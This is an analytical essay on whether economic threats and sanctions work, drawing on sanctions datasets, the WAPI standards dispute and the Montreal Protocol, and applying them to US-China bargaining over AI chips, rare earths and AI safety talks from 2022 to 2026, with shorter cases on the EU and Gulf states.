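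A score of 9 is a fairly low bar for success. It means that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal the sender only partly achieved. Sanctions succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the sender wanted something limited, such as the release of a political prisoner, but only about 30 per cent of the time when it wanted to weaken another country's military or force some other major change. They succeeded in 46 per cent of cases between countries on cordial terms and 19 per cent of cases between adversaries. Most of the successes against adversaries also involved military force or the threat of it. A dispute between the United States and China over advanced AI would involve both a major goal and an adversary, the two conditions under which sanctions succeeded less often.

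Largely unilateral US sanctions succeeded in 10 of 16 cases between 1945 and 1969, but in only 10 of 52 between 1970 and 2000. One possible reason for the decline is that targets had found other suppliers and lenders.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 cases, out of 115, that an earlier edition of the study had counted as successes. He accepted only five. He argued that force had directly or indirectly settled 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded, six did not meet his definition of sanctions, and three were unclear.

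Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a success. Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve political goals by themselves, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions helped. The broader test suits a threat to cut off chips better, since a government would probably combine that threat with other pressure. However, this test makes the threat's own effect harder to isolate.

Pape left trade disputes out of his count but did not deny that economic pressure can work in them. He also treated the strategic embargo as a separate category, in which a state denies an adversary particular goods to slow its military progress. If the American chip controls are such an embargo, they could succeed even if China never concedes anything.

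### Threats that nobody had to carry out

If a threat works, the sender has no reason to impose sanctions. A study of imposed sanctions therefore misses the threats that worked best. To correct this, the TIES dataset, described in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), also includes threats. It has 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat. Nearly half concern trade alone.

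| What counts as a success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, partly or fully | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives in or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender achieves more of its goals than the target does | 454 | 32% | 44% |

Of the 576 successes under the second definition, 262 (45 per cent) came before the sender had imposed any sanctions, so a study of only imposed sanctions would have missed them.

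It would be a mistake, though, to divide 262 by 567 and conclude that 46 per cent of threats work. Threats that ended in sanctions had failed to win a concession on their own, so they belong in the calculation too. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, used an earlier version of the data, covering 1971 to 2000. Their sample has 664 cases that began with a threat, and the figures they give imply that senders went on to impose sanctions in exactly half. If that was also true of the whole period, about 23 per cent of threats succeeded before any sanctions began, compared with 37 per cent of imposed sanctions. (Both figures treat unknown outcomes as failures.)

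So governments often carry out threats, which never happens in Nash's model. But sanctions do not always mean a lasting breakdown, since half the TIES cases ended within a year.

The selection problem can also hide what makes threats work. If a joint threat by several states were much more frightening than a threat by one, for example, the selection problem could hide that difference.

| | Targets that concede to the threat | Targets that face sanctions | Targets that concede to the sanctions | Success rate of imposed sanctions | Success rate overall |
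|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 threats by one state | 20 | 80 | 16 | 20% | 36% |
| 100 joint threats | 50 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 60% |

Joint action made a large difference, but the targets it persuaded conceded before sanctions were imposed. An analyst who looked only at imposed sanctions would therefore wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

Some bias remains even when the data include threats. A government that expects a threat may change its policy before anyone makes one, and TIES records only explicit threats. Senders may also avoid threats they expect to fail. The success rates therefore describe the threats governments chose to make, and threats against other targets might do much better or worse. The rates also do not measure how far a threat shifted the terms of a deal, which is what bargaining theory predicts.

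### Several states against one

Among TIES cases with known outcomes, the target gave in at least partly in 51 per cent of the multilateral cases and 31 per cent of the unilateral ones. Hufbauer and colleagues found no such advantage on average, since senders had about as much international support when they failed as when they succeeded. But successful senders had more support than unsuccessful ones in cases where the sender sought a major policy change or tried to weaken an opposing military.

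Bapat and colleagues tested 18 possible explanations for the success of sanctions by running a statistical model with every combination of them, 262,143 in all. Having several senders had no consistent effect. Threats and imposed sanctions were both more likely to succeed when the senders acted through an international institution and when the cost to the target was high.

An institution may help sanctions succeed by keeping members from abandoning a restriction or by settling which of them bears the losses. But institutions may also take up cases in which their members already agree and expect to win, so the correlation between institutional involvement and success does not prove that institutions cause it.

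The cost to the sender had no consistent effect, although in bargaining theory it matters as much as the harm to the target. This could also be a selection effect, if governments seldom make threats that would be very expensive to carry out.

A powerful state can also use separate threats to weaken an agreement among many other states. The United States objected to the International Criminal Court and threatened governments that had joined it, demanding treaties that would exempt Americans from prosecution. TIES records one case for each target, so this campaign accounts for 71 of the 186 non-trade disputes from 2000 to 2005. Separate deals also help the threatening state because no other state shares in what the target concedes.

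### The WAPI dispute

China tried to make WAPI, its own standard for securing wireless networks, compulsory in place of the security built into Wi-Fi. *WAPI* (Rollins 2004), a presentation for an American industry council, dates the start of the dispute to May 2003, when China issued two standards that would take effect that December. After talks with the industry, China postponed the date to June 2004. Cromer (2005) explains in *China's WAPI Policy* that foreign companies could get the technology only by working with one of about two dozen Chinese firms that the government had chosen. China cited security as the reason for the requirement, but Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was any safer than Wi-Fi.

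Chinese buyers wanted foreign chips, and foreign chip makers wanted to sell in China, which InternetNews' *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline* called the world's fastest-growing market for wireless equipment. Intel had reportedly spent more than $300 million worldwide promoting Centrino, its package of laptop chips with Wi-Fi, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Top US Officials Successfully Defend IEEE's WiFi Standard*. Intel and Broadcom, another American chip maker, said they would stop selling the affected chips in China once the rule took effect.

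The industry was divided over WAPI. InternetNews' *Intel Tells China* reported that two competitors, Atheros and Texas Instruments, would support it. But in May 2004 the Consortium Standards Bulletin listed Texas Instruments among the companies that refused. Any supplier willing to adopt WAPI would have weakened the threat, because China could have bought from it instead.

Intel's refusal may not have been a threat in the strict sense. Western chip makers feared having to share their most valuable designs with Chinese partners, according to the Consortium Standards Bulletin. If Intel preferred losing sales to sharing its designs, it would have stopped selling anyway, and China had good reason to believe that it would. eWeek's *Intel Continues Opposition to Chinas Wireless Security Protocol* (2004) reports that Intel's chief executive said the company would keep selling Centrino until 1 June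 and hoped to resolve the dispute before then.

The American government joined in that March, when the secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative wrote to two Chinese vice premiers, arguing that forced partnerships broke China's commitments to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, reads the letter as an implicit threat to bring a WTO case. The threat was plausible because the United States filed its first WTO case against China that month, over a tax on chips.

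Meanwhile, China was trying to improve its own fallback. A Chinese company was due to release the first WAPI network cards and access points on 8 April, according to Network Computing's *First Chinese WAPI Products Released* (2004). But two weeks later, after a day of talks in Washington, Vice Premier Wu Yi agreed to postpone the rule indefinitely, as eWeek's *China Delays Proprietary Wireless Encryption Protocol* (2004) reported. China would also revise WAPI in response to comments from Chinese and foreign companies, according to CIO's *China agrees drop WAPI standard*.

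Nobody had stopped selling chips or gone to the WTO over WAPI, so a list of imposed sanctions would leave out this success. The case fits the theory, but it does not show which threat mattered most or that threats alone decided which standard won. When WAPI later went to a vote at the International Organization for Standardization, it lost to the Wi-Fi standard. Slides by Ellinger (2006) list the voters' objections, including that WAPI's encryption was secret and that it did not work with existing equipment.

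### Choosing a point on the frontier

Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that disputes over standards are mainly about who gains most from coordinating. Countries that want their telephone or radio systems to work together would rather have any common rule than none, but they want different rules. Each possible rule is a different point on the Pareto frontier, so switching from one to another would leave some country worse off. Countries therefore cannot settle the choice with more information or better monitoring.

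Krasner thought that power usually decides disputes over standards. A strong state can influence who takes part, who moves first, and what the others would gain or lose, for instance by linking the standard to another issue. Only changing what the others would gain or lose involves a threat. In the WAPI dispute, Wi-Fi had the first-mover advantage, and China used access to its market to change the payoffs.

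Krasner's evidence came from global communications. Countries' radio signals interfere with each other, so they need to cooperate to share frequencies. They set up common rules, and developing countries used their votes to change some of them in their own favour. But states with observation satellites could photograph other countries without anyone's cooperation, and they did so without agreeing to ask permission first.

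AI safety tests probably lie somewhere between the two. A developer can run both American and Chinese tests on the same model, at some expense, so failing to agree on one set of tests would do less damage than putting two transmitters on one frequency. Each side can therefore hold out longer for the tests it prefers.

### Going ahead without the others

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber described "go-it-alone power", a way to change another country's fallback without threatening it. If a group can benefit from an agreement among its own members, it can go ahead without outsiders. The outsiders may then join even though they would have preferred no agreement at all.

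Suppose that A, B and C each get 3 units from ordinary trade, and that an agreement among all three is worth 11 in total. Nash's solution gives each of them 3.67. If A and B first form a bloc that gives them 4 each and leaves C with nothing, those payoffs become the new fallback, and Nash's solution then gives A and B 5 each and C 1. C joins because 1 is better than nothing, but it had 3 before the bloc existed. A and B did not need to bind themselves to anything, since the bloc made them better off whatever C did.

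One of Gruber's main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. He argues that the 1988 trade agreement between the United States and Canada excluded Mexico and left it worse off than before, and that Mexico sought a deal of its own because it could no longer choose the old arrangement. But Mexico's government had already begun to open its economy and might have wanted free trade anyway. Gruber's account depends on what Mexico would have done if its neighbours had never signed, which nobody can observe.

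A group of countries with a large market could use go-it-alone power to spread its AI safety tests. If the members buy only tested systems, foreign developers have a reason to have their systems tested. But outsiders may gain from a pacing agreement, because they can catch up while the members slow down and face less risk from the members' AI. The group would need further measures to make staying out unattractive.

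### How the Montreal Protocol kept countries from staying out

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, faced the same problem. Countries signed it to cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that stayed out would still benefit from a healthier ozone layer, and it could also sell CFCs to customers whose old suppliers had cut production.

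The protocol therefore restricted trade with non-parties. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them and, later, stop exporting CFCs to them. Members also had to restrict imports of products containing CFCs from non-parties. A non-party could escape these restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

The economist Scott Barrett analysed this design in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) and earlier work. He argued that trade restrictions can change the incentive to join once enough countries have joined. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each of ten countries can cut pollution at a cost to itself of 3 units, and each cut gives every country, including the one that makes it, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 2 units. If all ten cut, each gains 7, but any one country would gain 2 more by not cutting while the other nine did.

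Now suppose that trade between any two countries is worth half a unit to each, and that members refuse to trade with outsiders. If k of the other nine countries have joined, joining changes a country's payoff by

−2 + k/2 − (9 − k)/2 = k − 6.5

The first term is a country's net cost of cutting, the second is the trade it gains with members, and the third is the trade it loses with outsiders. A country gains by joining if at least seven others have joined, and otherwise does better to stay out or leave. The same restriction can therefore produce a treaty with no members or one with all ten.

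Barrett stressed that requiring a minimum number of members can help a treaty get past such a threshold. In the example, the treaty could take effect only once eight countries had ratified it, so no country would have to make cuts or give up trade before enough others had joined. The Montreal Protocol required at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption.

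The members also had to be willing to carry out the restriction. In the example, each member loses half a unit by refusing to trade with a single outsider, so they might prefer to keep trading with it. Barrett answered that trade could let production move to the outsider and undo part of the members' cuts. If each member would lose more than half a unit that way, the threat is credible without any further commitment.

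Every country eventually joined the protocol. The trade restriction probably helped, but so did other things. Companies developed substitutes for CFCs at a fairly low cost. A US government estimate cited by Barrett put the American benefit from cutting CFCs unilaterally at about $1.4 trillion, against a cost of $21 billion, so the largest economy had reason to act whatever other countries did. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was set up, which suggests that the offer of money mattered as well as the threat of restricted trade. Members rarely had to use the restriction against a country that stayed out, so a list of imposed sanctions would miss this success too.

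### Which conditions fit chips and AI rules

| What helped the Montreal Protocol | Chips and common AI tests | A pacing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members controlled goods that outsiders wanted | Yes, for advanced chips and the machines that make them | Yes, but outsiders can use the chips they already have |
| Inspectors could trace the goods | Partly, since chips are physical but customers can rent them from abroad | Less well, since developers can copy a model or improve an algorithm in secret |
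| Substitutes were cheap | Running another test may be fairly cheap | There is no obvious substitute for a lead in capability |
| A large country gained by acting alone | Possibly, if the tests prevent accidents at home | Doubtful if a rival would catch up |
| Compliance ended the restriction | Only if governments are willing to lift it | Only if they do not also want it for security |

The last row is a choice governments can make. A club of chip suppliers could promise access to any country that accepted agreed tests and inspections, as the Montreal Protocol exempted countries that met its limits. Heim and O'Keefe's proposal to trade compute for safety rules works much the same way.

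The size of the outsider is harder to change. In the ten-country example, suppose that one country will never join and that trade with it is worth 4 units to each of the others instead of half a unit. Even if eight countries have already joined, a ninth would lose 4 units of trade with the outsider and gain only 4 units of trade with the members. It would also lose 2 by cutting, so it would stay out, as would the others. A restriction on trade with non-members might therefore spread AI rules among smaller countries that need American chips, but it would work much less well if those countries also depended on China and China refused to join.

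## Chips, minerals and AI talks between the United States and China, 2022 to 2026

The dispute between the United States and China is the closest real case to the chips and minerals example. Each government has restricted the other's access to something it needs, and the two have also talked about AI safety since 2024. The order of events matters because a restriction can only have led to a concession that came after it.

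### Controls and counter-controls, 2022 to 2025

The United States first restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to the A800 and H800, versions of its chips that Nvidia sold specifically in China, and tried to stop shipments through other countries, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). American chip makers lost sales as a result. Washington did not offer to lift the controls in return for a concession, so they were not a threat in the strict sense.

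American export controls barred companies based in China from buying the best chips, but it seemed that these companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider US chip controls. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The United States kept its chip controls despite the ban, which lost Chinese exporters some sales and gave other countries a reason to develop their own supplies.

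The next exchange, in 2025, had more effect. Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods above 100 per cent. That April China put strict controls on some rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, missiles and drones, and it later added more. According to a syndicated report carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Xi used rare earths to make Trump retreat from those tariffs. The controls also stopped a proposed rule that would have extended American sanctions to many more Chinese companies.

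In the chips and minerals example, A loses 2 units from a mineral cut-off and gets 5.5 of the 10 units when both sides make threats. With a loss of 3 units, the threats would cancel out and each side would get 5. With a loss of 4, A would get only 4.5. The events of 2025 look most like the last case, perhaps because a factory without magnets stops within weeks, while a laboratory without new chips falls behind more slowly.

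Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States lowered some tariffs, and China eased its restrictions on rare earths and suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

Chinese mineral exports recovered only partly. In May 2026 the news site Semafor reported that exports of yttrium and dysprosium, two rare earths, were still far down and prices far up. Rare-earth shipments remained well below their earlier level in November, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The article quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, who says Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises step by step. Like the slow licence described earlier, this gradual approach lets China keep up some pressure during the truce and still have something to offer at the next meeting.

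Restricting supply also hurts China. Rachel Ziemba, a geopolitical analyst quoted by the Emirati newspaper The National, points out that the more China does it, the more it encourages other producers. But new mines and refineries take years to build. Semafor expects that American price floors, stockpiles and investments in mining companies will make no real difference until well after Trump leaves office.

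### The chips that China hardly bought

After the Busan meeting, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not the company's most advanced. In January 2026 the United States began to review applications one by one (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the US government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

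China accepted little of Washington's offer of Nvidia AI chips. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to the Ukrainian news report *Nvidia повністю перекриває експорт потужних процесорів штучного інтелекту до Китаю* (izvestia.kiev.ua). The Vietnamese news report *Nvidia ngừng xuất khẩu chip AI H200 sang Trung Quốc* (Thanh Niên) relays an estimate that about 600,000 H200s meant for Chinese customers were stuck in Hong Kong.

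In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China. A 25 per cent tariff on that whole sum would have raised about $600 million. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Bessent spoke that week of a "paucity of orders" from China, which he linked to its efforts to build its own chips. Chinese companies still had a use for American ones, however. The stranded H200s suggest that customers wanted them but their government held them back, and Chinese companies were also renting better chips abroad.

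China's restraint in buying foreign chips makes sense as a defence. Schelling advised acting before the other side makes its threat. By buying fewer foreign chips now, a country gives its own chip makers more customers, so a later cut-off would hurt it less, although it has less compute in the meantime.

### The May and September summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The US think tank CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), thought Xi wanted to extend the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

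Before the second summit, held in Washington in September, the syndicated report that NDTV carried quoted Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai as saying that China wanted an end to "containment measures", such as export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies, in return for cooperation on AI. China agreed to talks on AI without getting this, although it did get the truce extended from 10 November to 10 January.

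The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The next round of the dialogue is due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

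American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in May 2024, when the United States had a comfortable lead and China had not yet used rare earths against the chip controls. At the September summit, Xi asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

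On 3 November the Democrats won the midterm elections. On 16 November the Commerce Department released its rule on remote access.

Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is about the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to these companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres already serving these companies had 90 days to apply for a licence.

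American companies soon lost business because of the rule. By 26 November Nvidia had put orders on hold in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, apparently until the government explained how to get a licence. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 per cent more than the year before. That figure doesn't measure how much business the rule puts at risk, because a company can book a sale in Singapore and ship the goods elsewhere.

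The United States may not be able to keep the rule in place. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules did not cover the sale of computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It now says that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. If a court disagreed, China would face a much weaker restriction. This fits Schelling's point that a statute commits a government more firmly than a regulation does.

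China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said at the meeting that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced the "joint guardrails", and Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The US government broadcaster VOA reported that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

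Its scope is also unclear. Bessent first said that it covered "any military decisions" made by AI, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being. Most uses of AI in a war, such as choosing a single target, would fall under the first description but perhaps not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war.

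### China keeps the minerals flowing

China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of its minerals ban on 24 November, three days before the suspension was due to run out, bringing it into line with the rest of the truce. China could easily have punished the United States for the chip rule by letting the suspension lapse, which would have required no new announcement. Shortly after the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines said it would buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit.

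By then the United States had gone ahead with the rule, so China had reason to carry out the threat it had made the week before. Whether its restraint makes its next threat less believable depends on why it held back. The Straits Times reported that Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China still had many options and was being patient while the United States decided what it wanted. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case the next chip measure went further.

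Trump had also given Beijing a reason to wait by lobbying Nvidia to take back Huang, who favours selling chips to China. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called the reinstatement a huge victory for the Chinese but thought they had probably planned the extension beforehand. The Straits Times found no evidence that the reinstatement and the extension were connected.

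The truce was under strain again within a week. On 30 November China placed export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts. It cited national security, so it is unclear whether these were the promised countermeasures. Hours later, three US agencies warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China. The next day, new Chinese investment rules took effect, letting Beijing restrict foreign companies it accuses of harming Chinese investors, as Kommersant's *Капитал с поднебесной защитой* (2026) reported.

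The United States had also just announced plans for 20 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, the level China had already accepted. According to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*, Washington warned that it could double them if trade talks collapsed. This is the clearest threat in the case because Washington specified both the consequence of having no deal and how to avoid it, but it concerns trade and has no stated link to AI. The two presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, before the truce ends on 10 January.

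### How much compute the controls could take away

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting from overseas data centres, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips.

Rhodium Group compared two American policies in December 2026. In one, the United States strictly enforces its limits on chip rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. In the other, it takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent chips through the largest American cloud companies. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use.

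| | Transactional approach | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, if China struggles to make more chips | 5 | 17 |
| 2030, if China succeeds | 3 | 5 |

Rhodium puts the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese compute at 6 without strict enforcement or the new arrangement for renting through American companies. If American compute stayed the same, a rise from 6 to 12 would mean that Chinese companies lost half of theirs. In the Institute for Progress forecast, rented and smuggled compute makes up about 40 per cent of China's total. Losing all of it would raise a ratio of 6 to about 10, and losing the H200s could account for some of the remaining rise to 12. The results are similar, but the two estimates may define compute differently, so this is only a rough check.

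The 2030 figures show how much the threat depends on Chinese factories. If China struggles to make chips, strict enforcement leaves it with about 70 per cent less compute than the transactional approach would. If it succeeds, the loss is 40 per cent. (Both calculations again hold American compute fixed.)

Compute is also only an input, so a country with half as much as its rival may still build AI that is more than half as good, especially if its companies can copy American methods. How far the rule lowers China's disagreement payoff depends on what Beijing thinks the lost compute is worth, which published estimates of compute can't show.

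### Why Americans disagree about using it

American hawks, a group in which Rhodium includes Anthropic, think the next few years may decide the AI race. They expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors. If that gives the leader a decisive advantage, they argue, the United States should use its lead in compute while it has one. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its AI development only if China slows too. Bessent makes the more immediate argument that an American lead is the best defence against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models.

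The sceptics expect AI to keep improving gradually. Huang argues that tighter controls would only push China to become self-reliant sooner, and that the United States does better by keeping Chinese companies dependent on its chips. He said on a podcast in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also favoured selling American chips to China. Trump has drawn on both camps' views. He wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

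Rhodium's estimates help show where the two sides disagree. If the sceptics are right that strict enforcement would lead China's chip industry to succeed where it would otherwise fail, the gap in 2030 would be 5 under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, 12 instead of 7, but that would justify the policy's drawbacks only if something decisive happened before the lead shrank, as the hawks expect.

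China's response to the H200 weakens the sceptics' case. Beijing limited imports of chips that Washington was willing to sell, so it seems determined to build its own industry whatever the United States does. But that effort makes the hawks' advantage temporary. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* quotes Chinese analysts who say that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already do much of the work of running AI models. One of them, Xiang Ligang, admits that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for some time.

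Chinese officials object that the US controls stretch the idea of national security, interfere in trade between China and other countries, and break what the two presidents agreed. The last complaint matters most for bargaining, because if a new restriction can follow a deal within weeks, China has less reason to make concessions for the next one. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that he thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage AI risks together while it keeps its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

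### What the threats bought

China's threat to withhold minerals achieved the most. It helped lower tariffs and stopped the wider sanctions rule, and for a while it probably also discouraged further chip restrictions. In the September report carried by NDTV, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, said that Washington had to "tread carefully" because of China's control of rare earths. The November rule shows that this deterrent had limits.

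American tariffs helped secure some mineral shipments and farm purchases. By November China was on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026, but had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised.

The chip controls do not appear to have led to any AI commitment. In September, Xi had already asked for AI to stay under human control, so the November rule cannot explain why he said it again in Shenzhen. The American demands reported around the meeting were for farm purchases, rare earths and the release of two detained Americans. The United States did not say publicly that it was using chips to get an AI agreement.

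The earlier controls might still have helped indirectly. A country that expects to stay behind has more reason to want limits on the leader, so four years of restrictions could have made China keener on AI talks. Jiang, however, says that the controls damage the trust such talks require. One case is not enough to tell which effect was larger.

Shared interest is a simpler explanation for the AI results. A channel for reporting incidents protects both sides and requires little of either. The same is true of a promise to keep humans involved in major military operations, as long as neither side planned to do otherwise. Fudan University (2026) argued that the May summit had made discussion of AI more pragmatic and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. But this explanation works best for measures that require little. It does not show that the two governments would agree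 on a limit that made one of them give up its lead, because they have not tried to negotiate one.

### Domestic politics and patience

Domestic politics explains much of the timing of American policy changes. The decision to license the H200 followed months of lobbying by Huang. The rule on remote access, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, followed an election defeat and a scandal. Policy changed when one group in Washington gained influence over another, regardless of how that affected a deal with China.

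In another report in The Straits Times, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Chinese officials blame the latest restrictions on divisions within the US administration, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. Xi has his own reasons to avoid a crisis before the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027. If each government is holding back for domestic reasons, the truce is weak evidence of how much harm either threat could do.

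Threats that offset each other would also produce a standoff, because they would not change the terms of a deal but would give both governments reason to avoid a breakdown. This explanation fits their behaviour since Busan better than it fits 2025, when the United States gave way on tariffs. It could account for the weak AI terms, since neither side could force the other to accept more.

One way to separate the effect of threats from that of shared interest would be to see whether the terms change when one threat becomes stronger. The November rule strengthened the American position, and the AI terms hardly changed. But the presidents met only three days after its release, before anyone knew how strictly the United States would enforce it, and Washington had not offered to relax it in return for better AI terms.

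Both threats will probably weaken as each country develops its own supplies, so it matters which country can wait longer. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks Xi's aim at the summits was to prolong the talks. Delay would suit China if its chip industry grew before the United States had replaced Chinese minerals. It would suit China much less if, as the hawks believe, American compute will matter most in the next few years. In Rubinstein's model the more patient side gets the larger share, and Trump has only two years left in office, while Xi will probably win a fourth term in 2027.

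## Threats among allies, host countries and AI developers

The United States has also used chips to pressure friendlier governments. On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened "substantial additional Tariffs" and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech*. This was a threat in the strict sense because he named both the penalty and the way to avoid it.

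### Europe's rules and American chips

Trump did not name a government, but the EU was an obvious target. Its Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and its Digital Services Act covers illegal content and other risks online. Trump claimed that measures like these "give a complete pass" to China's largest technology companies (Butler, 2025, *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech*), although both laws apply to TikTok.

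The two sides had published a joint trade statement four days earlier. It capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent, and the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. If Trump carried out his threat, European exporters would face higher tariffs and European data centres would run short of chips, but American chip makers would lose those sales. The EU could also retaliate, since a 2023 EU law allows trade restrictions in response to economic coercion and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

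The European Commission answered that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). Eleven days after the threat, the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion over its advertising business. In December it fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million. The US then threatened to restrict European service companies and banned a former EU commissioner and four campaigners from entering the country. But by the end of 2025, it had not restricted chip exports to the EU or raised tariffs over the digital rules.

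In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. About three quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States, so its fallback if talks failed was much worse than the EU's.

The EU did soften its AI rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the delay became law in July 2026. American pressure may have contributed, but Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies had already asked for a two-year pause when Trump made his threat in August. The technical standards that companies needed were also late.

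AI developers have put pressure on the EU too, usually by threatening to withhold products. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Meta went further in 2024 and withheld new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but the Act still took effect.

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. The refusal was a weak threat because Meta would still have to obey the Act and find another way to show that it complied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, so the Commission had little reason to rewrite it for Meta.

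### What Gulf states gave for chips

The Gulf states had to bargain with the United States because they could not buy the chips without an American licence. Refusing a licence did the United States little direct harm, although Nvidia lost sales. The restriction was already in place and the United States would lift it if offered acceptable terms, so it worked like the suspended licence in the earlier example.

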